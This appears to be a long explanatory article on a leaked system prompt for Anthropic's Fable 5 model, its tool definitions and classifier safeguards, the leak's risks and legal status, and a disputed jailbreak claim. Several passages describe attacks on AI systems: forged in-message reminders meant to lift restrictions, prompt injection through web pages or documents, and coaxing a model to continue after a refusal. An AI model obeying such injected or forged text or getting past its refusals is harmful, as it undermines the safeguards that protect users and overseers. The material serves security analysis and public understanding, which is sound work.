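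The rules go further than the reasons the text gives for them. The ban on reproducing poems has no exception for works whose copyright has expired, so it would cover a Shakespeare sonnet, which anyone may print. The rule works as intended in one of the text's examples, where a parent asks for the first verse of "Let It Go" for a daughter's birthday party and Claude offers to write an original poem about an ice princess instead.

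Some of the limits are also hard to follow together. One forbids summaries of 30 words or more that could stand in for the source, while another recommends a summary of two or three sentences, which would usually be longer.

A separate section on citations tells Claude to wrap each claim from a search in tags that identify the supporting sentences. The label "0-2", for example, means document 0, sentence 2. This lets a reader trace a claim to its source and discourages Claude from adding claims that the source doesn't support. But the section also forbids quoted words inside the tags, even a short phrase, which contradicts the file's own example of good copyright practice, where a quotation appears inside them.

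### Creating files

When a user wants a document, spreadsheet or program, Claude works on a small Linux computer that the app provides. Before writing anything, it must read the relevant "skill", a folder of advice on one type of file. The text lists nine skills, for formats such as Word, PDF and PowerPoint and for tasks such as designing web pages. Claude must read them because, according to the text, they contain facts about this computer that it could not have learned in training, such as which software is installed. If Claude skipped this step, it might produce a presentation that looks broken when the user opens it.

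Two of the worked examples have Claude read skills for data analysis and for Markdown, a simple text format, but neither skill is among the nine listed. The examples may be older than the list, or the capture may have missed two entries.

Claude must then copy finished files to an output folder and call a tool that displays them, because users can't see the folder where it drafts. Without that last step, Claude could report that a document was ready and leave the user with nothing to open. It should also keep its closing message short, because the user wants the file, not an account of how Claude made it.

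Claude should put a blog post or story in a file, even if the user asks for it casually, because the user will probably copy or publish it. It should keep a strategy or summary in the chat, even if the request is formal. When in doubt, Claude should avoid Word documents, which take much more time and many more tokens.

The thresholds for short programs conflict. Under one rule, Claude should create a file for more than ten lines of code, but under another, it should not make an artifact for code of up to 20 lines that answers a question. The text defines an artifact as a file written with the same tool, so a 15-line program that answers a question falls under both rules.

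The computer can reach only approved internet addresses, most of them sites where programmers download software. If Claude can't reach a site, it should tell the user that they can change their network settings. The folders with the user's uploads and the skills are read-only, so Claude has to copy a file before editing it.

### Apps that call Claude

An artifact can send its own requests to a Claude model, a feature nicknamed "Claudeception". For example, if a user asks for a text adventure that responds to whatever the player types, Fable 5 writes the game, and the finished game then sends Claude a request for each new scene.

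The second model is Claude Sonnet 4, not Fable 5. The code must always request the version dated 14 May 2025 and limit each answer to 1,000 tokens. Fable 5, the most capable public model of June 2026, would therefore be writing apps that run on a model more than a year old, even though the same file lists Sonnet 4.6 among the current models. Cost could explain this, or Anthropic may not have updated the line.

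Fable 5 must also leave out the secret key that developers normally use to pay for such requests, because the app supplies it. Anyone who opened an artifact with a key written into its code could copy the key and spend the owner's money.

Other instructions cover ordinary programming mistakes. The second model retains no information between requests, so the game has to send the player's health, inventory and history every time. If the game needs an answer in a fixed format, the request must tell the second model to return only that, since even a friendly opening sentence would make the answer unreadable to the program. The program should also handle failed requests without crashing.

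### How a tool definition works

Claude can't check the weather by itself, so the app supplies a tool for it. The tool's definition is one of the shortest in the posted text, but it contains the main elements of the longer ones.

| Field | What the posted text contains | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Name | weather_fetch | Identifies the function |
| Description | Use for a forecast, or for a question about taking an umbrella; skip for climate, past weather and small talk | Helps Claude decide when to call it |
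| latitude | A number | Locates the place from north to south |
| longitude | A number | Locates the place from east to west |
| location_name | Text, such as "San Francisco, CA" | Labels the result |
| required | All three inputs | Rules out incomplete requests |
| additionalProperties | false | Rules out inputs that the function doesn't expect |
| title | WeatherParams | Labels the set of inputs for programmers |

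The description also covers units, with Fahrenheit for users in the United States and Celsius for everyone else.

If someone in San Francisco asks whether to take an umbrella, Claude writes a short marked block with the tool's name and its three inputs. The app detects the block, gets the forecast and adds it to the context, and Claude uses it to answer. The app does everything except generate the text. The tool's definition takes up space in the prompt whether or not the user mentions the weather.

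Some tool descriptions contain rules of conduct that are not in the section with that name. One tool lets Claude ask a question with tappable buttons, but if the user is upset about a bad day, Claude should just listen. Another is for drafting messages, and Claude should use it to offer two or three strategies when the stakes are high, such as a gentle nudge or a firmer push, and a single draft when they are not. Other descriptions include details meant for engineers, such as a setting in the tool for opening web pages that tests a limit on requests without enforcing it.

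Accounts of the prompt disagree on the number of tools, and the total depends on what is counted. The copy from gsans defines 18. *The System Prompt Architecture Behind Anthropic's "Mythos" Tier* gives 22 but includes Claude's requests to Anthropic's service, which the posted text describes as code for artifacts, not as a tool. The file also mentions several tools without defining them, including tools for ending conversations, searching for other tools, opening a page in a browser and fetching documents from Google Drive.

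A list from April helps explain the gaps. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* reports that Willison asked Opus 4.7 to list its tools and got 23. These include all 18 in the posted text. The other five are two for looking through past chats, the one that searches for other tools, and two for showing visual displays. The account behind Pliny's capture may have had past chats switched off, and the display tools may have been unavailable or lost in the capture. The number of tools therefore probably varies between accounts, but this file defines 18.

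### One question, from start to finish

Suppose a user with web search turned on asks on 9 June 2026 who the prime minister of Japan is. The model has all the instructions in its context at once, so this example follows the order of the task rather than the order of the file.

1. Claude compares the date with its knowledge cutoff. More than four months have passed since the end of January, long enough for a government to fall.
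2. The question is about the current holder of a post, which the text names as a case for searching first. Claude should not ask for permission or offer an answer from memory.
3. Claude chooses the web search tool. The user's own files are irrelevant, and the rules on outside services exclude questions of general knowledge.
4. It writes a query of one to six words, such as "prime minister of Japan". If it includes a year, the year must be 2026.
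5. One search should be enough. If the results conflict, Claude should search again, and if they name somebody unexpected, it should generally believe them.
6. Claude replies in a sentence or two of plain prose, in its own words, with a citation tag around the name. It should leave out its knowledge cutoff, which the text calls "unnecessary and annoying to the user" in this setting. It should not create a file.

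If the user then asked whether the prime minister is doing a good job, the rules on political balance would apply. Claude could withhold its own opinion and fairly describe what supporters and critics argue. If the user had asked about George Washington, Claude would have answered from memory, since his status will not change.

If Claude were following Anthropic's published prompt and had no web search, it would instead name whoever held the post at the end of January and suggest turning search on. So two people could ask the same model the same question on the same day and get different names, with both answers following the instructions.

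The posted text's instructions are not always so clear. In one of its examples on files, a user asks about the top video game companies by net worth, and Claude is supposed to answer directly without tools. But company values change daily, so under the search rules Claude should look them up. The example may mean only that Claude should not create a file, but Claude has to infer that from context.

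### Reminders and imitations

The six reminders that Anthropic may add during a conversation concern images, cybersecurity, the system, ethics, intellectual property and long conversations. The file mentions these reminders but doesn't include their text, so it doesn't show what they instruct Claude to do.

The prompt explains only the reminder for long conversations. The system prompt sits at the start of the context, so after hours of chat it may be many thousands of words away from the latest message. Anthropic therefore attaches a reminder to the end of the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions. Claude should follow the reminder where it is relevant and otherwise carry on as normal.

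The reminder arrives in the user's message, so any user can imitate it. They can end a message with an official-looking tag and a note, supposedly from Anthropic, that lifts the restrictions for this conversation, and Claude has no password or signature to check.

According to the prompt, real reminders never loosen Claude's restrictions, so Claude can judge a supposed reminder by its effect. A fake reminder that makes Claude more careful could still get through, but it would do much less damage, since the worst likely result is an unhelpful answer. The rule's weakness is that it is only text in the context, and a clever enough forgery may still persuade the model.

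Web pages pose a similar problem because they can contain instructions aimed at any AI model that reads them, a technique known as prompt injection. The search rules classify pages that instruct AI models to carry out such attacks as harmful content, along with material that promotes violence or election fraud. Claude should ignore these pages if they appear in its search results.

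## What the text says about the Mythos-class tier and the safeguards

A short paragraph near the top of the posted text introduces Fable 5 as the first model in the "Claude 5 family", places it in the Mythos-class tier and links it to Mythos 5. According to the text, Fable 5 has extra safety measures for "dual-use capabilities", meaning skills that both defenders and attackers can use, while approved organisations get Mythos 5 without those measures. If a user asks how the two differ, Claude can point them to Anthropic's launch post.

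The Mythos-class tier is above Claude Opus. SitePoint lists Anthropic's tiers in ascending order as Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Mythos, all of which are Claude models. The names are easy to confuse because "Mythos" is the name of the tier and also part of the name of one product in it, Mythos 5. Fable 5 is a Mythos-class model but is not Mythos 5.

### The same claims in the launch post

Anthropic had already announced the tier in its launch post when Pliny posted the text, and the prompt itself gives the post's address.

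| Subject | Posted text | Launch post |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | Mythos-class, above Claude Opus | "Mythos-class", with Opus 4.8 as the "next-most-capable model" |
| Relation to Mythos 5 | Same underlying model | Same underlying model |
| Ranking | "the most intelligent generally available model" | More capable than any model Anthropic had made generally available |
| Safeguards on Fable 5 | "additional safety measures", without details | Classifiers for three subject areas, with Opus 4.8 answering instead |
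| Access to Mythos 5 | Approved organisations, without those measures | A small group of partners, with safeguards lifted "in some areas" |

The paragraph in the prompt adds almost nothing to the launch post. The main text of the post doesn't use the phrase "Claude 5 family", but anyone could have guessed it from the model's name. The prompt's claim about intelligence is slightly bolder, since it appears to cover other companies' models as well as Anthropic's. That broader claim had some support at the time. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8.

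The launch post is more precise about safeguards than the prompt. In it, Anthropic says access to Mythos 5 depends on the customer's work. Cybersecurity partners get the model without the cyber safeguards. Under a planned programme for biologists, Anthropic would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. A reader of the prompt alone might think that Mythos 5 comes in one version with all the extra measures removed.

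### Where the tier came from

The Mythos class was about two months old when Fable 5 came out. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos-class model. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic explains that it restricted Mythos Preview because of a sudden jump in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws on its own. That ability could help attackers break into systems as well as help defenders fix them.

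Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer models of this level to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards, and Fable 5 was the result. The day Fable 5 launched, Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview for the Glasswing partners at less than half the price. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, about twice the price of Opus 4.8.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards.

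### One set of weights, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but differ in the safeguards Anthropic runs around them. Their test results show how much difference the safeguards make.

On SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software engineering tasks, Mythos 5 scored 80.3 per cent, Fable 5 80 per cent and Opus 4.8 69.2 per cent. Ordinary programming rarely triggers the safeguards, so Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Mythos 5.

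The gap is wider on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which models carry out tasks by typing commands. Mythos 5 scored 88 per cent, Fable 5 84.3 and Opus 4.8 82.7. In 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's attempts, the safeguards stepped in and Opus 4.8 finished the task. If those attempts had been a random sample, Fable 5's expected score would have been:

(0.791 × 88.0) + (0.209 × 82.7) ≈ 86.9 per cent

The actual score was 2.6 points lower. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average for Opus 4.8, or models may have difficulty continuing work that another model started.

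### What happens to a flagged request

The posted text doesn't explain what the "additional safety measures" are. Anthropic explains them in the launch post and, at more length, in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

Suppose someone using the Claude app asks Fable 5 to find a weakness in a company's server software and write code to exploit it. As Fable 5 processes the request, a probe examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading and writing. The probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a safety classifier, in this case a second language model that Anthropic trained on examples of misuse. The system then uses the results from both to decide whether to block. Anthropic describes this two-stage design only for cybersecurity. The design probably saves money, because running a second language model on every harmless message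 would be expensive.

If the system blocks a request to Fable 5, the app sends it to Opus 4.8 instead and tells the user which model is responding. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Opus 4.8 may still refuse, since it has its own rules. Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* compares the two models' app prompts, which share much of their wording.

When the system blocks a request made to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, it returns a category of reason, but by default no other model answers. Developers can switch on automatic fallback or write their own code to try another model.

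At launch, Anthropic listed three areas that trigger a fallback:

- **Cybersecurity.** The classifiers cover offensive work in general, including tasks that a defender might also need to do. For these, Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 through a programme for verified security professionals.
- **Biology and chemistry.** Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer sure that this was enough, so Fable 5 falls back on most requests in these subjects. A student's harmless question about viruses may therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8.
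- **Distillation.** This means using one model's outputs to train another. Anthropic had previously found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities this way, and a copy might have none of Claude's safeguards.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards trigger in under 5 per cent of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. It chose cautious settings so that it could release the model sooner. The rate varies widely between users. Someone who writes birthday speeches may never see a fallback, while a security researcher could see one in almost every session. In one cybersecurity test, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average, so a fallback can come well into a task and not only on the first message.

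Whether Pliny later got past these safeguards is a separate dispute, and the posted prompt has little bearing on it.

### The safeguard that users could not see

The system card described a fourth safeguard, which the launch post did not list. It applied to requests for help developing the most advanced language models, such as designing the chips they run on or the systems that spread their training across many computers. The card no longer contains the original description, but Willison (2026) copied it into a blog post on 10 June.

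In this version, Fable 5 would still answer rather than fall back to another model, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful without the user knowing. The card named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. Steering vectors are sets of numbers that engineers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights that alter what the model does. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

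Anthropic argued that rival developers might use Claude to build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but without enforcement, the companies most willing to break those terms would gain the most. Anthropic admitted it was unsure how severe the risk was.

Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. A researcher who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened it. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calls it "shockingly hostile". Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* discusses the measure under the heading "A covert safeguard".

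Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. By 11 June it had apologised and told Wired it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Under the revised card of the same date, these requests fall back to an Opus model, as in the other three areas. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. *Behold Mythos!* makes a similar objection on grounds of competition, comparing the policy to Microsoft forbidding developers to build rival applications on Windows. Telling users about the restriction answers the complaint about secrecy but not the one about competition.

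The revised card still includes some history of the hidden version. Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and Anthropic saw signs of distress in Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that the launched version did not increase those signs.

The posted text contains no trace of the one safeguard that Anthropic hid from users, although Pliny posted the text while Anthropic's stated policy was still to hide it. This doesn't show that the safeguard was inactive. If Anthropic was modifying prompts, it would have done so only for certain requests, so a capture from an ordinary session would have missed the changes. The public learned about the safeguard from page 13 of Anthropic's system card.

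### The claim that the leak revealed a secret, unrestricted model

Some accounts credit the leak with exposing the link between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Black & White Path says the prompt reveals that the two models are closely related. *The System Prompt Architecture Behind Anthropic's "Mythos" Tier* says one lesson from the leak is that Fable 5 shares its weights with "the unrestricted Mythos 5".

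Anthropic announced Mythos 5's name, price, intended users and relationship to Fable 5 in a public post that same day, so the model was not secret. The data leak in March may have caused some of the confusion, but it was unrelated to Pliny's file.

Calling Mythos 5 "unrestricted" is also wrong, because Anthropic decides who can use it and removes safeguards only in the areas that a partner needs. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days to check for misuse. Mythos 5 went through the training that shapes Claude's behaviour. In Anthropic's automated tests, it showed misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them do harm, at a low rate close to that of Opus 4.8.

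The forum post adds that Fable 5 "relies entirely on safety classifiers". The classifiers are roughly what distinguishes Fable 5 from Mythos 5, but they are not its only safeguard. Its training, which is the same as Mythos 5's, also helps keep it safe, as do the rules in its system prompt in the app, including one against writing malicious code for any reason. In the server example, Fable 5 should refuse to write the exploit even if the classifiers missed the request.

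### The claim that Fable 5 is "not a model"

The mislabelled copy from gsans describes Fable 5 as a model in its opening lines, as do Anthropic's launch post and system card. This contradicts another popular reading, based on the same copy, that the prompt shows Fable 5 is "not a model" but an agent system, meaning software that plans a task and carries it out with tools over many steps.

Much of the file is about tools, which the Claude app supplies. Fable 5 itself produces only text, and developers can use it through the API without the app's prompt or its Linux computer.

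Anthropic's tests help distinguish the model from the system that gives it tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Mythos 5 scored 59 per cent without tools and 64.5 per cent with them. It got most of its score without tools, so it can't be the same thing as the system that provides them. For Terminal-Bench, Anthropic used a program called mini-SWE-agent, which passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Anthropic ran this program with its own models and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 83 per cent, against 88 for Mythos 5. Because the program was the same, at least some of the difference must come from the models.

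Fable 5 can work as part of an agent system. *Behold Mythos!* lists parallel subagents among its features. These are copies of a model that work on parts of a task at the same time. The posted text doesn't mention subagents or tasks that run for days, so it is poor evidence about such systems.

This reading is partly right. The product sold as Fable 5 includes classifiers as well as a model, and some of its answers come from Opus 4.8. Anthropic treats Fable 5's overall behaviour as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's when assessing its risks. But a service that switches between two models is not an agent, and the system prompt does not describe the switching or how it works.

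### The claim that the prompt contains the rules for switching to Opus 4.8

The text has no "downgrade policies", although Black & White Path lists them among the prompt's contents. Kuberwastaken's copy mentions Opus 4.8 only in its list of current models and the names developers use for them.

The passage on reminders, which Anthropic may send "when a classifier fires", could be mistaken for a description of the fallback. In a fallback, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. A reminder only adds text to the context, and Fable 5 carries on answering.

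The other passage tells Claude that the user can change models during a conversation, so earlier messages attributed to a different model may really have come from it. This could also help after a fallback, when the conversation might include an earlier answer from Opus 4.8, but the passage doesn't specify when Fable 5 should hand over a request.

None of the 18 tools in the posted text lets Fable 5 hand a conversation to another model. The closest is a tool for recommending other Claude apps, such as the one for spreadsheets.

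Pliny's file is incomplete, but it probably didn't lose a section on switching. Anthropic's published prompt has no such section either, and the system card places the decision in the probe and the classifier, which run outside the conversation. This is a sensible place for it, because if the rule were an instruction to Fable 5, a user could try to argue the model out of following it. Because a separate system decides, persuading Fable 5 that a request is harmless isn't enough to get an answer from it.

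## Judging the harm of the disclosure

Publishing a company's system prompt can be a serious security breach or almost harmless. It depends on what the prompt contains and how the company built the product around it. Four questions usually decide the matter:

1. Does the text contain passwords, access keys or personal data?
2. Does any protection fail once people can read the text?
3. Does the text help someone plan an attack?
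4. Does it give away work that competitors would otherwise have to do themselves?

### Passwords and personal data

None of the accounts of the posted text mentions a password, an access key or a stranger's personal data. The rule that Fable 5 must leave secret keys out of the apps it writes suggests that Anthropic also deliberately keeps them out of the prompt, where a capture could expose them.

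The text reveals a little about the account it came from, such as that memory was off. With memory on, the context might include stored notes about the user, so a capture could reveal much more. But this would put only the person who made the capture at risk, and they could delete the notes before posting it.

*Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak*, by the security company Penligent, discusses a similar worry about the next model. Pliny's capture of that model's prompt, posted in September, has long instructions on memory, which some people took as a sign that users' memories had leaked. Penligent found no evidence of this, and instructions for using memories don't contain anybody's memories.

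### Protections that depend on secrecy

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance for programmers, includes prompt leakage in its list of ten major risks for applications built on language models. But OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It links to Pliny's work in its references.

Attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules without seeing it, by sending requests and watching the replies. A model may also ignore its prompt, so a rule that must always hold needs something more reliable to enforce it. OWASP holds that when a disclosure does damage, the underlying fault is that the developer stored something sensitive in the prompt or left the model to make a decision that ordinary software should make.

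Suppose a bank builds a chatbot that can make payments, with a limit of $5,000 a day for each customer. In a bad design, the prompt contains the limit and the password to the payments database, and nothing else enforces the limit. Anyone who reads the prompt can use the password to access the database directly. They also learn that they only have to persuade the model to send $8,000.

In a good design, the prompt can contain the same sentence about $5,000 so the chatbot can explain the rule to customers. But the payments system stores the password, adds up what the customer has sent that day and rejects any payment that would take the total over the limit. Even if a customer persuaded the chatbot that the limit no longer applied, the payment would still be rejected, so the bank could publish this prompt on its website.

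The Claude app's protections against the most dangerous requests don't depend on keeping the prompt secret. The classifiers that screen for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons run outside the conversation, so reading the prompt doesn't switch them off. The limits on which internet addresses Claude's Linux computer can reach are presumably settings of that computer, and the prompt only describes them.

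Other rules do seem to rely on Claude following its instructions, such as the 15-word limit on quotations, the ban on picking a food-delivery service for the user, and the rule against putting a photographed person's name into a search. OWASP recommends against relying on prompts for strict control where developers can avoid it, and someone may well talk Claude out of one of these rules. Secrecy would do little to prevent that, since a user can discover the quotation limit, for example, by asking for a long quotation.

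Disclosing the rule on forged reminders probably does little harm, even though secrecy might seem to matter most there because a forger benefits from knowing what real reminders are called. Anthropic lists all six names on its own website, and knowing them doesn't make Claude accept a reminder that loosens its restrictions.

### Anthropic's position

After Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July 2026, Anthropic published a post about its cybersecurity safeguards. The post lists activities that the safeguards do not cover, including techniques for getting Claude to reveal its system prompt. Anthropic says these techniques "are not cybersecurity risks", that it does not intend to prevent them, and that it publishes the prompts itself.

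This statement is about cybersecurity, so it leaves open whether a disclosure can cost Anthropic money or help a competitor. The remark about publishing is true of only a small part of the posted text. Anthropic also had a motive to play down an embarrassing episode.

Anthropic's conduct supports the statement, though. It had been publishing core prompts for about two years before Fable 5, and it evidently did not prevent captures after June. Penligent reports that Pliny posted the Fable 5.1 prompt, which had more than 270,000 characters, within hours of that model's release on 1 September.

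The same post contains a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different attack tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can obtain it

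If the first of the four scores is zero, the scoring ends and the finding is CJS-0. The posted prompt would get a zero there, because reading Claude's rules on citations and file formats does not by itself enable anyone to break into a computer. It would get the highest possible score for ease of obtaining, since anyone can download it, but that would not change the finding. However, Anthropic does not score such disclosures at all, because it considers them outside the scale's scope.

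Anthropic measures the gain from a jailbreak against what was already available at the time. In one of its examples, a jailbreak lets a model find the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero now because every scanner detects it. The same test is useful for judging a prompt disclosure, since text that Anthropic had already published can't do new harm. If the official page was online before Pliny's post, only the unpublished material could have added any harm.

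### Help in planning an attack

Penligent agrees that prompts should not hold secrets but argues that leaks still matter because they help with reconnaissance, the stage in which an attacker studies a target. A prompt can show which tools exist, when the model uses them, and what outside services it can reach. Penligent compares this to learning which database a website runs on, which helps an attacker choose methods to try even though it isn't a flaw in the website.

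OWASP also accepts that disclosure can help with other attacks. In one of its scenarios, an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids offensive content, external links and running code, then uses prompt injection to bypass those instructions and run code on the system. *Module 7*, training material from the security company F5, goes further and compares the impact of a disclosed prompt to that of leaked source code.

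For the Claude app, the most plausible danger is prompt injection through a web page or document against a user who has connected an email account or file store. Pliny's file would help an attacker plan this, since it gives the exact names and inputs of 18 tools, the layout of Claude's working folders, and the rules on when Claude should use a connected service.

Attackers could already get much of this elsewhere. Willison had got Opus 4.7 to list its tools simply by asking. Another capture of the Fable 5 prompt, *Claude System Prompt (claude.ai chat interface)* (2026), is a user-made page on Anthropic's own site. It has the same date as Pliny's post and summarises about 20 tool definitions, but carries a notice that the content is unverified. Someone planning a serious attack could probably make their own capture for the price of a subscription. It would be more up to date, and they could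 check it against the product. Pliny therefore saved attackers some time but probably didn't tell them anything they couldn't have found out themselves.

Penligent offers a rough formula for the risk of an AI agent:

risk ≈ exposure to injection × accessible data × power of the tools × autonomy × extent of possible damage

These quantities have no agreed units, so nobody can calculate a real score, but the formula helps explain why the same leak matters more for some users than others. Suppose, for illustration, that the posted text made a successful injection 10 per cent more likely. That would raise the first factor, and so the whole product, by 10 per cent for every user. Someone who uses Claude to plan dinners, with nothing connected to it, would still face almost no risk. For someone who has given Claude access to a company mailbox, the same increase could matter. Disconnecting the mailbox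 would reduce several of the other four factors, none of which would fall if the prompt were kept secret.

The reconnaissance argument is sound in general, but it is only a minor reason to consider this disclosure harmful. No account of the episode describes an attack that relied on the posted text, though this is weak evidence that none occurred, because attackers rarely explain how they prepared. Comparing the prompt to source code overstates the danger, since plenty of secure software has public source code.

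### Valuable work

Anthropic had not published most of the posted text, which took work to write and test. A competitor could study how Anthropic decides when a model should search the web, or how it describes a tool so that the model uses it at the right time. *The System Prompt Architecture Behind Anthropic's "Mythos" Tier* recommends the tool definitions to other developers for this reason.

The loss is limited partly because Anthropic openly teaches some of the same craft. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* explains how the company redesigned the prompt for its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic moved the instructions for code review and checking into skills, which the model reads only when it needs them. It also stopped loading every tool's full definition at the start, so it could offer more tools without filling the context. A competitor might learn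 more from this explanation than from the finished prompt, which rarely records what Anthropic tried first.

Many of the instructions are also useless outside Anthropic's products, because they refer to storage functions, output folders and a directory of connectors that nobody else has. The text also went out of date quickly, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks of those 84 days.

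The disclosure probably also embarrassed Anthropic. The file contains contradictory rules and an instruction to use a model more than a year old, and Anthropic's engineers would presumably have preferred to fix these before strangers read them. Public criticism of such mistakes may help the company correct them.

### Whether the law protects a prompt

US courts have not settled whether a system prompt can be a trade secret when users can get the model to recite it. The best-known lawsuit on the question began in February 2025, when the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a rival, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to access its product and then prompting the product to reveal its system prompt. Lawyers and law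 professors found the trade secrets claim the most interesting, but OpenEvidence also sued for computer fraud, breach of contract and hacking to reach copyrighted material.

Under US law, a trade secret must have value because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. OpenEvidence described its prompt as one of the company's "crown jewels", so the argument was mostly about secrecy. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains how companies in such cases have compared AI products to ordinary software. A company can sell a program to millions of people and still keep its source code secret, because the code is very hard to work out from the finished program. A prompt is much easier to recover, since any user with a login may get it by asking. The law firm Troutman (2025) asks whether details that users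 can freely get from a model can still qualify as a trade secret.

On 16 June 2025, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. According to an article on the legal site JD Supra, Pathway argued that prompting a public product to reveal its instructions is lawful reverse engineering (working out how something is made by examining it). This can be a strong defence to a trade secrets claim, because US law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. It does treat lying to get access as improper, so OpenEvidence's best reply was probably its allegation about stolen credentials.

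The court never had to choose between these arguments. OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint in August 2025, the same month another medical technology company, Doximity, announced it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence had already sued Doximity over similar conduct. On 23 October, OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway case "without prejudice", which left it free to sue again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the Pathway allegations in the Doximity case instead.

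A third suit, against Veracity Health, settled about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). The Doximity case lasted another year and grew to include competing lawsuits and allegations of harassment. Hughes (2026) reported on 20 October, in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, that those two companies had settled as well. All three cases ended without a final judgment. When the first one began, the law professor Camilla Hrdy said of companies' AI secrets that "we don't know what they are", in a comment republished by Rutgers, and the lawsuits have done little to clarify what those secrets are.

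Anthropic would have a harder case than OpenEvidence did. It publishes the core of its prompt and has said it doesn't intend to stop people from extracting the text, so it would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the prompt secret. A claim limited to the unpublished tool definitions would be somewhat stronger, but Anthropic's statement makes no exception for them. Pliny is also not known to have used anyone else's credentials and does not run a competing AI company.

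Copyright can still protect a text that everybody has read, and Pliny and others re-posted the prompt in full. Anthropic might also argue that extracting the prompt broke the terms of the user's account, although those terms would not bind someone who only read a copy. None of the accounts of the episode mentions legal action by Anthropic on any of these grounds.

### The jailbreak claim of 10 June

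Many people learned of the prompt alongside Pliny's more alarming claim to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Pliny made that claim on 10 June, the day after posting the prompt, and posted screenshots as evidence. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have got useful information on several sensitive subjects, including cybersecurity and chemistry.

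An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. The company said some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also said it had reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

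The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic reserves the term "true jailbreak" for one that defeats the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It described Pliny's approach as coaxing the model to continue after a refusal, a familiar weakness of nearly all language models. But Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and counts that training among its safeguards, so someone who talks Fable 5 out of a refusal has bypassed one. By the usual definition, Pliny may have had a real jailbreak that did not produce anything very dangerous.

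Anthropic later used the word "jailbreak" more loosely. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) divided jailbreaks into minor, narrow harmful and universal ones, and put those reported so far in the minor group. It did not name Pliny, but calling the reported jailbreaks minor is a milder position than denying that there had been one.

Outsiders can't easily settle where the disputed outputs came from, since Pliny has screenshots and Anthropic has the records of what its systems produced. The outputs may have come from the older model, Opus 4.8, after a fallback, in which case the screenshots would show the safeguard working. This is a guess, because Anthropic didn't name the model or models in its reported reply.

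Some commentators accepted the claim. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days" (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*). The post is two sentences long and doesn't mention Anthropic's denial. One reader replied that the achievement meant little because Pliny seemed to have needed skill and experience that most users lack.

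The other evidence about how well the safeguards held all comes from Anthropic. According to AlphaSignal, the system card reports that a public bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses, had drawn about 100,000 attempts by 5 June. On 30 June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour.

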